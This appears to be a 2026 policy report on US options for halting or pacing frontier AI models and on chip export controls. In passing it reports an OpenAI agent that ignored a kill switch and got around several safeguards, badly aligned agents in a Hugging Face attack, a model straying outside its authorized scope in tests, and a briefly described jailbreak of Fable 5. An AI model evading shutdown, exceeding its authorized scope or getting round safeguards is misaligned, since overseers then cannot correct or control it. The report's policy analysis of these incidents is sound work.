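The negotiators never agreed on how much power government should have, and had published no bill text by mid-September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a dispute over who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted on a role for government experts. Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, raised her own concerns on X. In *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, Gold (2026) expected the bill to face difficulties, though it was still the AI bill most likely to pass that year.

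By the end of the month the talks had stalled. Cruz had already canceled one committee vote on the subject before the August recess, and he said any new vote would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Any deal will now probably fall to the next Congress, when Democrats will run both the committee and the Senate floor.

### Corrective orders and emergency halts

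A corrective order is a milder power. Officials tell a company to fix a particular fault by a particular date, and the model can stay in use meanwhile. Lori Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act would add such orders, along with an Office of AI Security. After the Hugging Face attack, officials might have told OpenAI to repair its test environment before running more hacking tests. The damage that summer was far below any catastrophe threshold, so a corrective order may have been the most useful power to have. But Trahan has published only a summary, so it is hard to judge what faults would justify an order.

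The July bill already lets the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the secretary can issue a provisional order, lasting 45 days, on a preliminary finding. A final order needs a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only with a new finding. The developer can demand a quick hearing, where the secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to federal court in Washington. Disobeying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and doing so willfully would be a crime.

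Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran's AI Kill Switch Act sets much lower thresholds. The Department of Homeland Security could act after unintended AI conduct caused ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage, according to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. It could also act without any damage if a system sabotaged an instruction to shut down or hid its actions from monitors. Officials would have to match the order to the danger, so they might first make the company disable one ability or cut the system's computing power. But these powers have the same gap as the bill's reporting duty because they cover only systems that a company offers to outside users, and only if it earns at least $500 million a year from them.

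The bill would also make companies maintain the technical means to carry out an order. Such means can fail, as when an OpenAI agent did not respond to a kill switch and got around several other safeguards before staff intervened by hand, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*.

In November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of a SAFE AI Act, which includes emergency authority but is not yet a bill. Lau and colleagues noted that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, called the same month for authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

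Anthropic wants to make it harder for the government to halt a model. Under a draft bill it has circulated in Congress, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge before it could stop a model, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. No other agency could halt a model on its own.

### The suspension of Fable 5

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a government letter telling it to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most capable models. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed his order disclaiming any new license requirement. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). So the government caused the suspension, although its letter did not tell Anthropic to cut off Americans.

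The letter relied on export control law, which treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. The letter therefore covered foreign customers in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic shut both models down for everyone to make sure it complied. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised other developers to consider whether they need ways to check their users' nationality.

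The government's letter did not explain the danger in detail. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. The method was essentially to ask the model to read a piece of software and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known weaknesses that other public models could find without a jailbreak. It added that recalling models over such narrow jailbreaks would essentially stop new releases across the industry.

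Anthropic had an incentive to play the flaw down, and the officials may have known something they did not share. But they lifted the controls 18 days later, on 30 June, after the company agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Officials also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, DW reported.

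The episode weakens the claim that Washington cannot stop a model, but it is also a good argument for writing that power into law. Anthropic itself said that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Under the July bill, the secretary would have had to find that a catastrophe was imminent. If the jailbreak was as minor as Anthropic says, it could hardly have supported that finding. The bill would also make its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophe. They could still cite some other national security reason, so the bill might not prevent a repeat.

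### What other existing law allows

Trump said on 14 September that existing authorities were adequate, which Reuters took as a sign that he would not sign new rules. The Fable order supports his claim on speed, but export controls are an awkward tool for stopping a model. They exist to keep technology from foreigners, and Congress has exempted most decisions under them from the usual court review of agency action. The president's emergency economic powers are similarly limited to threats that come largely from abroad, so neither tool fits a case in which an American company's own model escapes during a test.

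The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which opened an inquiry into the leading laboratories this year, can act against American companies that treat consumers deceptively or unfairly. Its remedies can include deleting models, as in 2021, when it made the photo app Everalbum delete facial recognition models built with users' pictures. But that settlement came long after the company had built the models. A consumer protection law would also be hard to apply to a break-in at another company's server.

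Congressional committees can demand documents and testimony, but they cannot order a company to pause a model, though an investigation can embarrass one into doing so. Hawley's subcommittee is already investigating the Hugging Face attack. After the election, Senator Ed Markey joked that Democrats would need to "plant new forests" for all their subpoenas, Lau and colleagues reported.

### Liability afterwards

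People harmed by an AI model can already sue its developer for negligence, though they may struggle to prove that the model caused the harm. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have gone further, making developers liable by statute if their models caused or materially enabled critical harms, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *The State of State AI Law* (2025). Later state bills dropped this provision. The Leadership Now roadmap recommends federal liability rules. The Institute for Security and Technology sees liability for severe harms, with no blanket exemption, as the backstop for the duties in OpenAI's blueprint.

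Liability appeals to people who distrust regulators because it requires no advance approval, but it works badly for the largest disasters. If a company worth $1 trillion has a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, the expected harm is $10 billion. The owners can lose at most the company, so their expected loss is only $1 billion, and they have no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Insurance requirements could narrow the gap if insurers were willing to sell the coverage.

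### Delay, capture and free speech

The objection about delay applies mostly to approval before release. Developers change their models often, sometimes to fix a security flaw, and a strict license could delay those fixes as well as new products. An emergency halt delays nobody until officials use it, but it cannot recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. For open-weight models, approval before release is the only one of the four powers that could keep a dangerous model out of circulation.

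The worry that a license would help large companies applies only partly to a power to stop models, which puts little burden on a startup that never receives an order. But Anthropic has drafted rules for its own industry, and people will be suspicious of them however sensible they are. Stopping one company's model also helps its competitors, who would have a reason to send officials evidence of its flaws. Officials could also use the power to punish a company they dislike. Anthropic was in court against the Pentagon that spring, and although there is no evidence that this led to the Fable order, the suspicion is hard to dispel when the process is secret.

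Companies might also claim that blocking a model violates the First Amendment. Courts have treated computer code as speech in some cases, and they are especially hostile to government stopping speech before anyone hears it. They have not settled whether a model or its output counts as speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. If other courts decided that it was, a halt would be more likely to survive with a short time limit, a quick hearing and the burden of proof on government, all of which the July bill includes.

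The hardest objection to answer is that nobody agrees on what "unsafe" means. The U.S. House of Representatives defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as one that is "foreseeable and material", without giving a probability. Reuters could not determine what the Senate negotiators meant by reasonable care. Supporters can reply that judges have applied undefined standards of care for centuries and have not always deferred to industry habits. In 1932 an appeals court held a tugboat company liable for not having working radios, even though most tugs had none.

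That reply works better for liability, where a court judges harm that has already happened, than for a decision to block a model that has not yet hurt anyone. The Kill Switch Act partly avoids the problem by listing things a model has done, such as resisting a shutdown. An official can check a log for these actions, if the log is accurate, without predicting how many people might die.

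## The case for slowing frontier development

An order to halt a model affects one company, while its competitors carry on. Some researchers, executives and members of Congress want to slow the whole field through pacing, a temporary pause or a ban. Supporters of pacing want governments and companies to build the means to slow down, and to use them when safety work falls behind. A temporary pause would stop the development of stronger models until a set date or until developers met some condition. A ban would prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost every mental task, until its builders could show that it was safe. People often confuse these proposals, although Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and the best-known advocate of pacing, calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

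### The employees' letter

By 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of frontier AI companies had signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier", 267 of them anonymously, according to a copy of the list in akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*. A week later, more than 1,300 had signed. The signatories said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", Fortune (2026) reported. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools for automated AI development.

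The frontier lab employees who signed the open letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. That probably helped to attract signatures, since someone who opposes a slowdown today can still want the option later. The letter shows that concern about the pace extends well beyond a few people who have resigned, but it doesn't show what most staff think, because the companies employ many times the number who signed.

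Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem that made the signers want government involved. Suppose two companies would both prefer to spend six more months on safety. If only one does, it loses customers and staff to the other, and the public faces much the same danger from the competitor's model. So each keeps going, even though both would prefer to slow down together. They could both slow down if each could see what the other was doing and someone could penalize cheating, which is roughly what the signers meant by "tools."

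Representative Josh Gottheimer endorsed the letter on 4 August. He also went further than the signers' request by calling for clear, mandatory rules on AI (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026).

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei asked for an actual slowdown on 12 September and gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build new ones. The second was that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a large group of badly aligned agents would do. He worried that in six to twelve months a similar group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This forecast depends on the agents becoming much more capable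 while their behavior stays as bad.

Amodei also explained why he had not supported a slowdown in 2023, when an open letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent, so he thought safety researchers would have had little to study during a pause. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine. He thinks researchers could greatly reduce the risk if a slowdown gave them an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities.

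Amodei's first step is for each company to give outside evaluators, such as METR, continuing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety promises, examine how it trained its models and report incidents. The second is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. This would need government support because of the antitrust risk. The third is for democratic governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, if they can find ways to verify it. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that he would meanwhile keep advanced chips from China.

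Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also supported the proposal, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Musk did not expect research itself to slow, and thought companies could withhold new abilities from the public instead. That would not address Amodei's first concern, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

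In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that a race between unrestrained companies was dangerous, but did not want the industry to police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that held every company in place would suit the leader best. Amodei has since conceded that nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves fully, and has proposed legislation. Even the first step, giving evaluators employee-like access, has proved difficult. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the laboratories have let evaluators in but not given them full access of this kind, partly because they have trade secrets to protect.

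### Waiting periods and limits on superintelligence

On 30 November, Amodei published his outline for a law, and OpenAI published its own proposal a few hours later. Amodei's outline has five principles: risk assessments, mandatory testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that builds AI, and pacing. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that regulators could block a company from training a model or using it internally, as well as from selling it.

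The speed limit is the easiest part to turn into a rule. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reported that after training a model that advances its abilities, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help develop a more powerful one. A 90-day wait would allow at most about four such rounds a year, and a 60-day wait about six, however fast the models worked. Anthropic is experimenting with 14 days, which would allow 26. The rule would cap the number of rounds but not their size, so a company might make a bigger advance in each one.

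Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how far AI may surpass people. They argued that even a system that shared human intentions could slip out of control if people could no longer understand what it was doing. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Under their proposal, companies would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold, and the first threshold would depend on whether companies could reliably monitor a model's behavior.

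OpenAI wants to set the thresholds using perplexity combined with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of ten means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations. It is a continuous measure that tends to fall as models improve, so it suits a threshold better than an exam that every new model passes.

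However, laboratories divide text differently and test on different text, so their scores are hard to compare. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges this problem. He also concedes that perplexity misses gains from letting a model reason step by step, which has produced much of the recent progress. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's published scores because they come from its internal code. OpenAI also did not specify who would enforce the limits, so its proposal would need more work before it could become law.

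### A pause or a ban

A cautious company could accept all the arguments above and still build superintelligence. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, called for a prohibition on developing it until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and controllably and the public strongly supports building it. The AI Safety Newsletter counted more than 50,000 signatures. The signers ranged from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, to Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist.

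The best argument for a ban is that it would shift the burden of proof to developers. Under pacing, development continues unless evaluators or officials find a reason to slow it. That works if warning signs appear early enough and people can repair what goes wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, argue that neither condition holds for superintelligence. They say that developers don't know how to give the AI systems they train exact goals, and that there will be no second attempt once a system can outwit everyone. If they are right, a year or two of extra safety research may well not be enough. Amodei thinks careful work can make the risk very small, though Mowshowitz complains that he asserts this without explaining why.

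MIRI researchers published a draft treaty in November 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the usual threshold in American law, and monitor smaller runs down to 10^22. Countries would have to register any cluster with more computing power than sixteen H100 chips. The treaty could ignore smaller clusters because even sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations. It would also outlaw research toward superintelligence, though people could keep using existing AI. The researchers conceded that governments did not yet have the political will for such a treaty.

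A conditional pause is less drastic. In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett proposed that whenever a model failed a test for dangerous abilities, its developer would stop certain work, and other developers, once told, would stop related work too. They would all resume after analyzing the danger and meeting agreed safety thresholds. This treats competitors more fairly than halting only one company, but it gives each of them a reason to use easy tests.

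Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on new AI data centers in March 2026, to last until Congress passed national safeguards. Companies could still have trained stronger models on the chips they already had, so it was not a pause on frontier AI in MIRI's sense. The proposal also addressed the complaints about electricity and jobs that helped Democrats in November.

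Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country and company joined it. Amodei usually objects both that authoritarian states would build the technology first and that its benefits are too great to give up. His answer would separate these objections, since a treaty could in principle remove the first but not the second.

### What the companies have paused

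Anthropic's safety policy, first published in 2023, committed it to stop training more capable models if it could not keep its safeguards adequate, whatever its competitors did. The third version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge, and the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode counted this among the reasons to distrust Anthropic, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The change has some logic, since a careful company that stops alone may leave frontier development to careless ones. But it also means that Anthropic would not pause during a close race, when companies have the strongest incentive to neglect safety.

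Both leading companies then stopped some of their work anyway. Several of these halts involved reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards a model for good answers or completed tasks.

| Announcement | What stopped | For how long | What continued or resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 18 August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks | Other work that met its new controls |
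| OpenAI, 18 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The run resumed, and GPT-6 Astra began reaching customers on 3 September |
| Anthropic, 31 August | Hacking evaluations by outside groups, and riskier training environments | Several weeks | Sales and new releases |
| OpenAI, late September | Other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Until it was confident of its safeguards | Sales of released models |
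| Anthropic, 30 November | The first stage of training for its next frontier model | At least six weeks, to January | Smaller research projects |

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. This may be the clearest case of a company giving up a product for safety reasons, though OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell. OpenAI cites its September halt as proof that a company loses ground by being cautious when it can't tell whether its competitors are being equally careful.

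Anthropic's delay was different because, according to Amodei, no incident prompted it. The company wanted to protect its weights better and improve how its models behave, and it moved more than 100 additional employees to that work. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Amodei called six weeks "substantial" in an industry where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem worried. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, less than two weeks after it went public. The company had announced new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, so customers were not waiting for an overdue product.

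By early December, none of these halts had lasted longer than a few months, and each company decided what to stop and when it was safe to restart. Amodei has promised to extend the delay if he is not satisfied in January. A competitor cannot confirm that he will do so, or even that the training has stopped.

### Checking a slowdown through compute

Embedded evaluators could confirm a slowdown at a company that let them in. For a company or country that did not, verification would have to start with the chips. This is similar to nuclear inspections, where officials count fuel and equipment because they cannot read a government's intentions.

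Chip counts set a ceiling on what someone could have trained. Inspectors can compare serial numbers in a data center with the manufacturer's sales records and look for missing chips. If a company owns 10,000 H100s and runs them at about 40% of their theoretical maximum speed, it needs more than nine months to reach 10^26 operations, so a claim that it trained nothing that large last month is easy to believe. But a count cannot show what the chips were used for, and it misses any that smugglers diverted before the inspectors arrived. Checking the location of exported chips would partly address the smuggling problem.

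Electricity use helps to find large sites. With its server and cooling, an H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts, which a utility would notice. Ten thousand need about 14 megawatts, about as much as an ordinary data center or a large factory. Power records also show how heavily chips are used, but serving customers can use as much power as training. Reinforcement learning is especially hard to distinguish from serving customers because the model spends much of its training time producing answers.

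Inspectors inside a building can see how its chips are connected. Training a large model requires very fast links between thousands of chips, while smaller groups of chips can serve customers, so a treaty could limit those fast links. But inspectors could not tell from the cables whether a particular training run had taken place.

Workload records could fill that gap. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips periodically save a snapshot of the weights they are working on, while developers keep a record of the data and settings they used. An inspector could take two snapshots, repeat the training between them and see whether the result matched. The match would not be exact, because of small rounding differences between chips. A dishonest operator could record the permitted work accurately and leave out the rest, so inspectors would need to check that the records cover all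 the chips' time. A site with 10,000 chips has 240,000 chip-hours a day. If the records account for only 200,000, the missing hours could keep nearly 1,700 chips running all day.

Repeating the training would also expose the developer's data and methods, so the two sides would have to agree on a secure place to do it. Governments have never run such a system on this scale. Evaluators embedded in a company could test parts of it now, which is one reason the first of Amodei's steps would make the other two easier.

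### New algorithms, hidden sites and the restart

Limits on compute become weaker as developers learn to do more with fewer operations. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. If that continued for two years, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would need an eighth as many. Someone with 10,000 hidden H100s could train it in about five weeks instead of nine months. A treaty could lower its threshold every year, but it would then cover more and more ordinary computing. This is why MIRI's draft also restricts research, which is much harder to inspect than a building. Supporters can reply that experiments need chips too, so a limit on compute should also slow algorithmic progress, though probably not stop it.

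The objection about hidden sites is stronger against a long ban than against a short slowdown. A secret cluster that needs most of a year to catch up can make little progress during a six-week delay. But over several years, a determined government might build one underground or divide the work among many small sites. MIRI's researchers would supplement inspections with intelligence gathering and whistleblower protections, since a frontier project needs hundreds of skilled people and some of them may disclose it.

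A slowdown must also end, and a company that kept buying chips and refining its methods during a pause could restart faster than everyone else. Progress could then catch up in a burst, leaving less time for safety work than if nobody had paused. Developers could reduce this danger by agreeing in advance on safety thresholds for resuming, as Alaga and Schuett suggested, and by increasing the scale of training gradually, but they would find such an agreement hard to reach. After Altman took employees through three proposals that the industry had discussed, The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that OpenAI would learn how hard it was.

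Trump has rejected a slowdown. He responded to Amodei's first essay by saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and said in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", a day after his administration announced a dialogue on AI with China. Amodei himself estimates that American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead if Chinese developers did not slow down too. This makes Trump's objection a serious argument against a long pause by the United States alone.

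This argument has less force against the employees' request, because the government could develop ways to verify a slowdown without ordering one. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends developing them through the talks with China and through national AI institutes elsewhere, and describes the aim as "option value". Without such methods, a president who changed his mind after a serious accident would have to ask companies and foreign governments to stop, with no reliable way to check that they had.

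## The case for controlling the supply of chips, and Nvidia's reply

The US government can slow some AI developers without anyone else's agreement by refusing to let them buy American chips, as it has done to China since October 2022. Nvidia argues that the policy costs American companies sales and helps Huawei, its main Chinese competitor, and for most of 2025 and 2026 the White House largely agreed. Nvidia then lost much of its support in Congress because of a scandal at the company.

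### Why start with chips

Building a frontier model takes researchers, data, algorithms and computing power. Researchers can move to another country, much of the data is on the internet, and algorithms can be sent by email, but chips are physical objects that someone has to make, ship and install. Nvidia's servers usually hold eight chips each, so 100,000 chips fill 12,500 servers.

Washington can also restrict the supply through a handful of companies. Besides Nvidia and TSMC, they include AMD, Nvidia's main American rival; three makers of fast memory; and ASML, a Dutch company that is the only builder of the machines that print the finest circuits. All are American or based in places that rely on American protection.

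China can design good chips but struggles to make enough of them. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, calls this the "central bottleneck" that keeps China from overtaking the United States in AI. Some Chinese researchers agree. In January, Alibaba's top AI scientist said he did not expect a Chinese company to lead the field within five years, mainly because of the shortage of computing power.

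Chip controls are also simpler to run than a licensing system for models, because officials don't have to judge whether a model is safe. But they don't stop an American company from training a dangerous model in California.

AI companies have their own interest in the policy. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has compared selling these chips to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Khawam points out that chipmakers profit from Chinese customers, who compete with American AI developers.

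### From the 2022 controls to the H200

The Commerce Department announced the first broad controls on 7 October 2022. They restricted the machines for making advanced chips, and they barred sales to China of chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed of their links to other chips. That covered Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia then designed and sold the A800 and H800, which computed about as fast but had slower links. A year later Commerce dropped the test of link speed to cover these chips too. Nvidia responded with the H20, which computes much more slowly, making it poor for training a large model, but has fast memory, so it is quite good for running one.

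In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued the AI diffusion rule, which extended license requirements for advanced chips to most of the world. Eighteen close allies could still buy freely. Most other countries faced a cap on the computing power they could import, partly to stop Chinese companies from getting chips through them. In May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

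In April 2025, Trump banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, then allowed them again within months. In December he decided to allow sales of the H200 too, which has more than six times the H20's computing speed. David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, argued that the United States would have more leverage if Chinese AI ran on American chips. The Treasury would also collect a 25% tariff, though critics questioned whether this was legal.

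Congress could have limited such sales that month. The Senate had passed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones, but negotiators dropped it from the final defense bill after Nvidia and the White House lobbied against it.

In January 2026, Commerce put the H200 decision into a rule, under which it would consider each sale on its merits instead of presuming refusal. Exporters had to certify, among other things, that their Chinese customers had checks to keep the military from using the chips. The rule also capped shipments of each chip to China at half its American sales. Khawam estimates that the cap would still allow nearly 900,000 H200s or their equivalent, about twice what Chinese factories were expected to produce in 2026. Janet Egan and James Sanders of CNAS warned that the certifications would be hard to verify, because buyers can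 pass chips on once they are in China.

### Licenses, rented chips and smuggling

By 11 May 2026, Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records that Lau and colleagues describe. These included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. If Tencent's chips were all H200s, which compute about as fast as H100s, and ran at 40% of their maximum speed, they could perform 10^26 operations in just under three weeks.

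None of the approved chips had shipped by that date. Washington's license terms caused some of the delay, as did Beijing's instruction to Chinese technology companies to pause their orders. Nvidia has since stopped sending H200s to China. The licenses therefore cannot explain any capabilities Chinese models had last spring, though they show how much Commerce was willing to allow.

Chinese companies could also rent computing power. A developer in Shenzhen can use chips in Malaysia over the internet, and because the chips never enter China, selling them to the Malaysian data center could be legal. Commerce addressed this on 16 November with an interim rule. Exporters now need a license for some shipments to foreign data centers that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports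 to China*. A data center operator may also need a license to start using chips it already owns for such a customer.

John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Nvidia had warned in July that the proposal could have "a material impact on our business", according to a Reuters article in The Standard.

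Smuggling is harder to measure. Researchers at CNAS estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had been smuggled into China the year before, with a median estimate of 140,000. That December, the Justice Department announced a case against a network that it said had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. If the median is about right, Commerce's approvals by May covered roughly six times as many chips as were smuggled in 2024, so the licenses would have mattered more than stopping all smuggling if the approved chips had shipped.

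Investigators have paid most attention to Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company that was a major Nvidia customer. Nvidia's general counsel put Megaspeed on a no-sale list in June 2025 after some inspections of shipments could not be carried out. Yet in November 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Bloomberg that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. He now says he does not remember when he learned of the ban on sales.

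Lau and colleagues, citing the *New York Times*, write that Commerce agents had been investigating Megaspeed for months when Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. On 23 November 2026, the department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its Entity List, which restricts what American companies can sell them. The Justice Department is still investigating.

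### Huang's resignation, return and testimony

"Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence", a 2024 paper, argues that governments can regulate AI through chips because chips are detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because a few companies dominate their supply chain. Nvidia opposes broad restrictions on sales to China. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called American export controls "a failure", saying that they had spurred Chinese companies to develop their own chips and that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years.

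Trump's part in this probably did more to change chip policy than the affair itself. Critics already suspected that Nvidia owed its export licenses to Huang's friendship with the president, and now Trump had helped Huang get his job back. Huang also confirmed that he had given $25 million toward Trump's White House ballroom. Representative Gregory Meeks, a New York Democrat, says the gift came months before the H200 approval, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. The timing does not prove that the gift influenced the approval.

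At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December, Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the senior Democrat, asked why the government had let Nvidia put profits ahead of national security, which she said was a bigger question than the affair itself (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang told the committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He blamed a supply chain in which the smuggler might be a customer of a customer's customer. He insisted that Nvidia had never knowingly diverted chips and had found no proof against Megaspeed (The Korea Times, 2026, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*).

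What Nvidia knew is also the main legal question. Export law treats a company that deliberately avoids learning a fact as if it knew it, so Nvidia could be liable even if nobody there confirmed that a customer was smuggling. The committee also authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Shortly before that hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott of South Carolina, agreed to let three chip bills into the NDAA. Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg reported that his approval was the last the bills needed. As of 4 December, negotiators had not released the final text and neither chamber had voted on it.

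The best known of the three is the AI OVERWATCH Act. News reports have described it variously as a 30-day review by Congress, an 18-month ban and a permanent ban, mostly because its sponsors have kept changing it:

| Version | Blackwell-class chips | H200-class chips |
|---|---|---|
| House bill, December 2025 | Same rules as the H200 | Commerce notifies Congress 30 days before approving a license, and Congress can block it by joint resolution |
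| House committee, January 2026 | Banned, with no end date | As above, but 60 days in summer |
| Senate bill, April 2026 | Banned, with no end date | The same notice periods, with no special procedure for blocking a license |
| Senate defense bill, July 2026 | Banned for 18 months | Commerce certifies to Congress that sales meet certain conditions before approving licenses |
| Agreement of 3 December, as reported | Banned for at least 18 months | Not yet public |

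The July version therefore combined a ban with a role for Congress, though WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) mentions only certification, not a power to block a sale. The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) adds that negotiators had shortened the ban from two years. Lau and colleagues described an updated version in November that would make the ban permanent. However, 18 months is probably the safer guess, because Eastland's account is newer and comes from people familiar with the negotiations. If Trump signed the bill this month, a ban of exactly 18 months would end in June 2028, about seven months before he leaves office.

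The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) separates the two classes of chip by "total processing performance", which is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. The Act sets the threshold for a ban at 21,000 and requires a license for chips scoring at least 4,800. An H200 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, scores about 36,000.

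The H20 scores just under another of the limits, 2,400. However, the bill separately covers any data center chip whose memory moves at least 1,400 gigabytes a second, and the H20's moves about 4,000. To stop Nvidia from designing another chip to fit under the limits, the Senate bill also applies the ban to any chip first sold after 1 January 2026 that scores at least 4,800.

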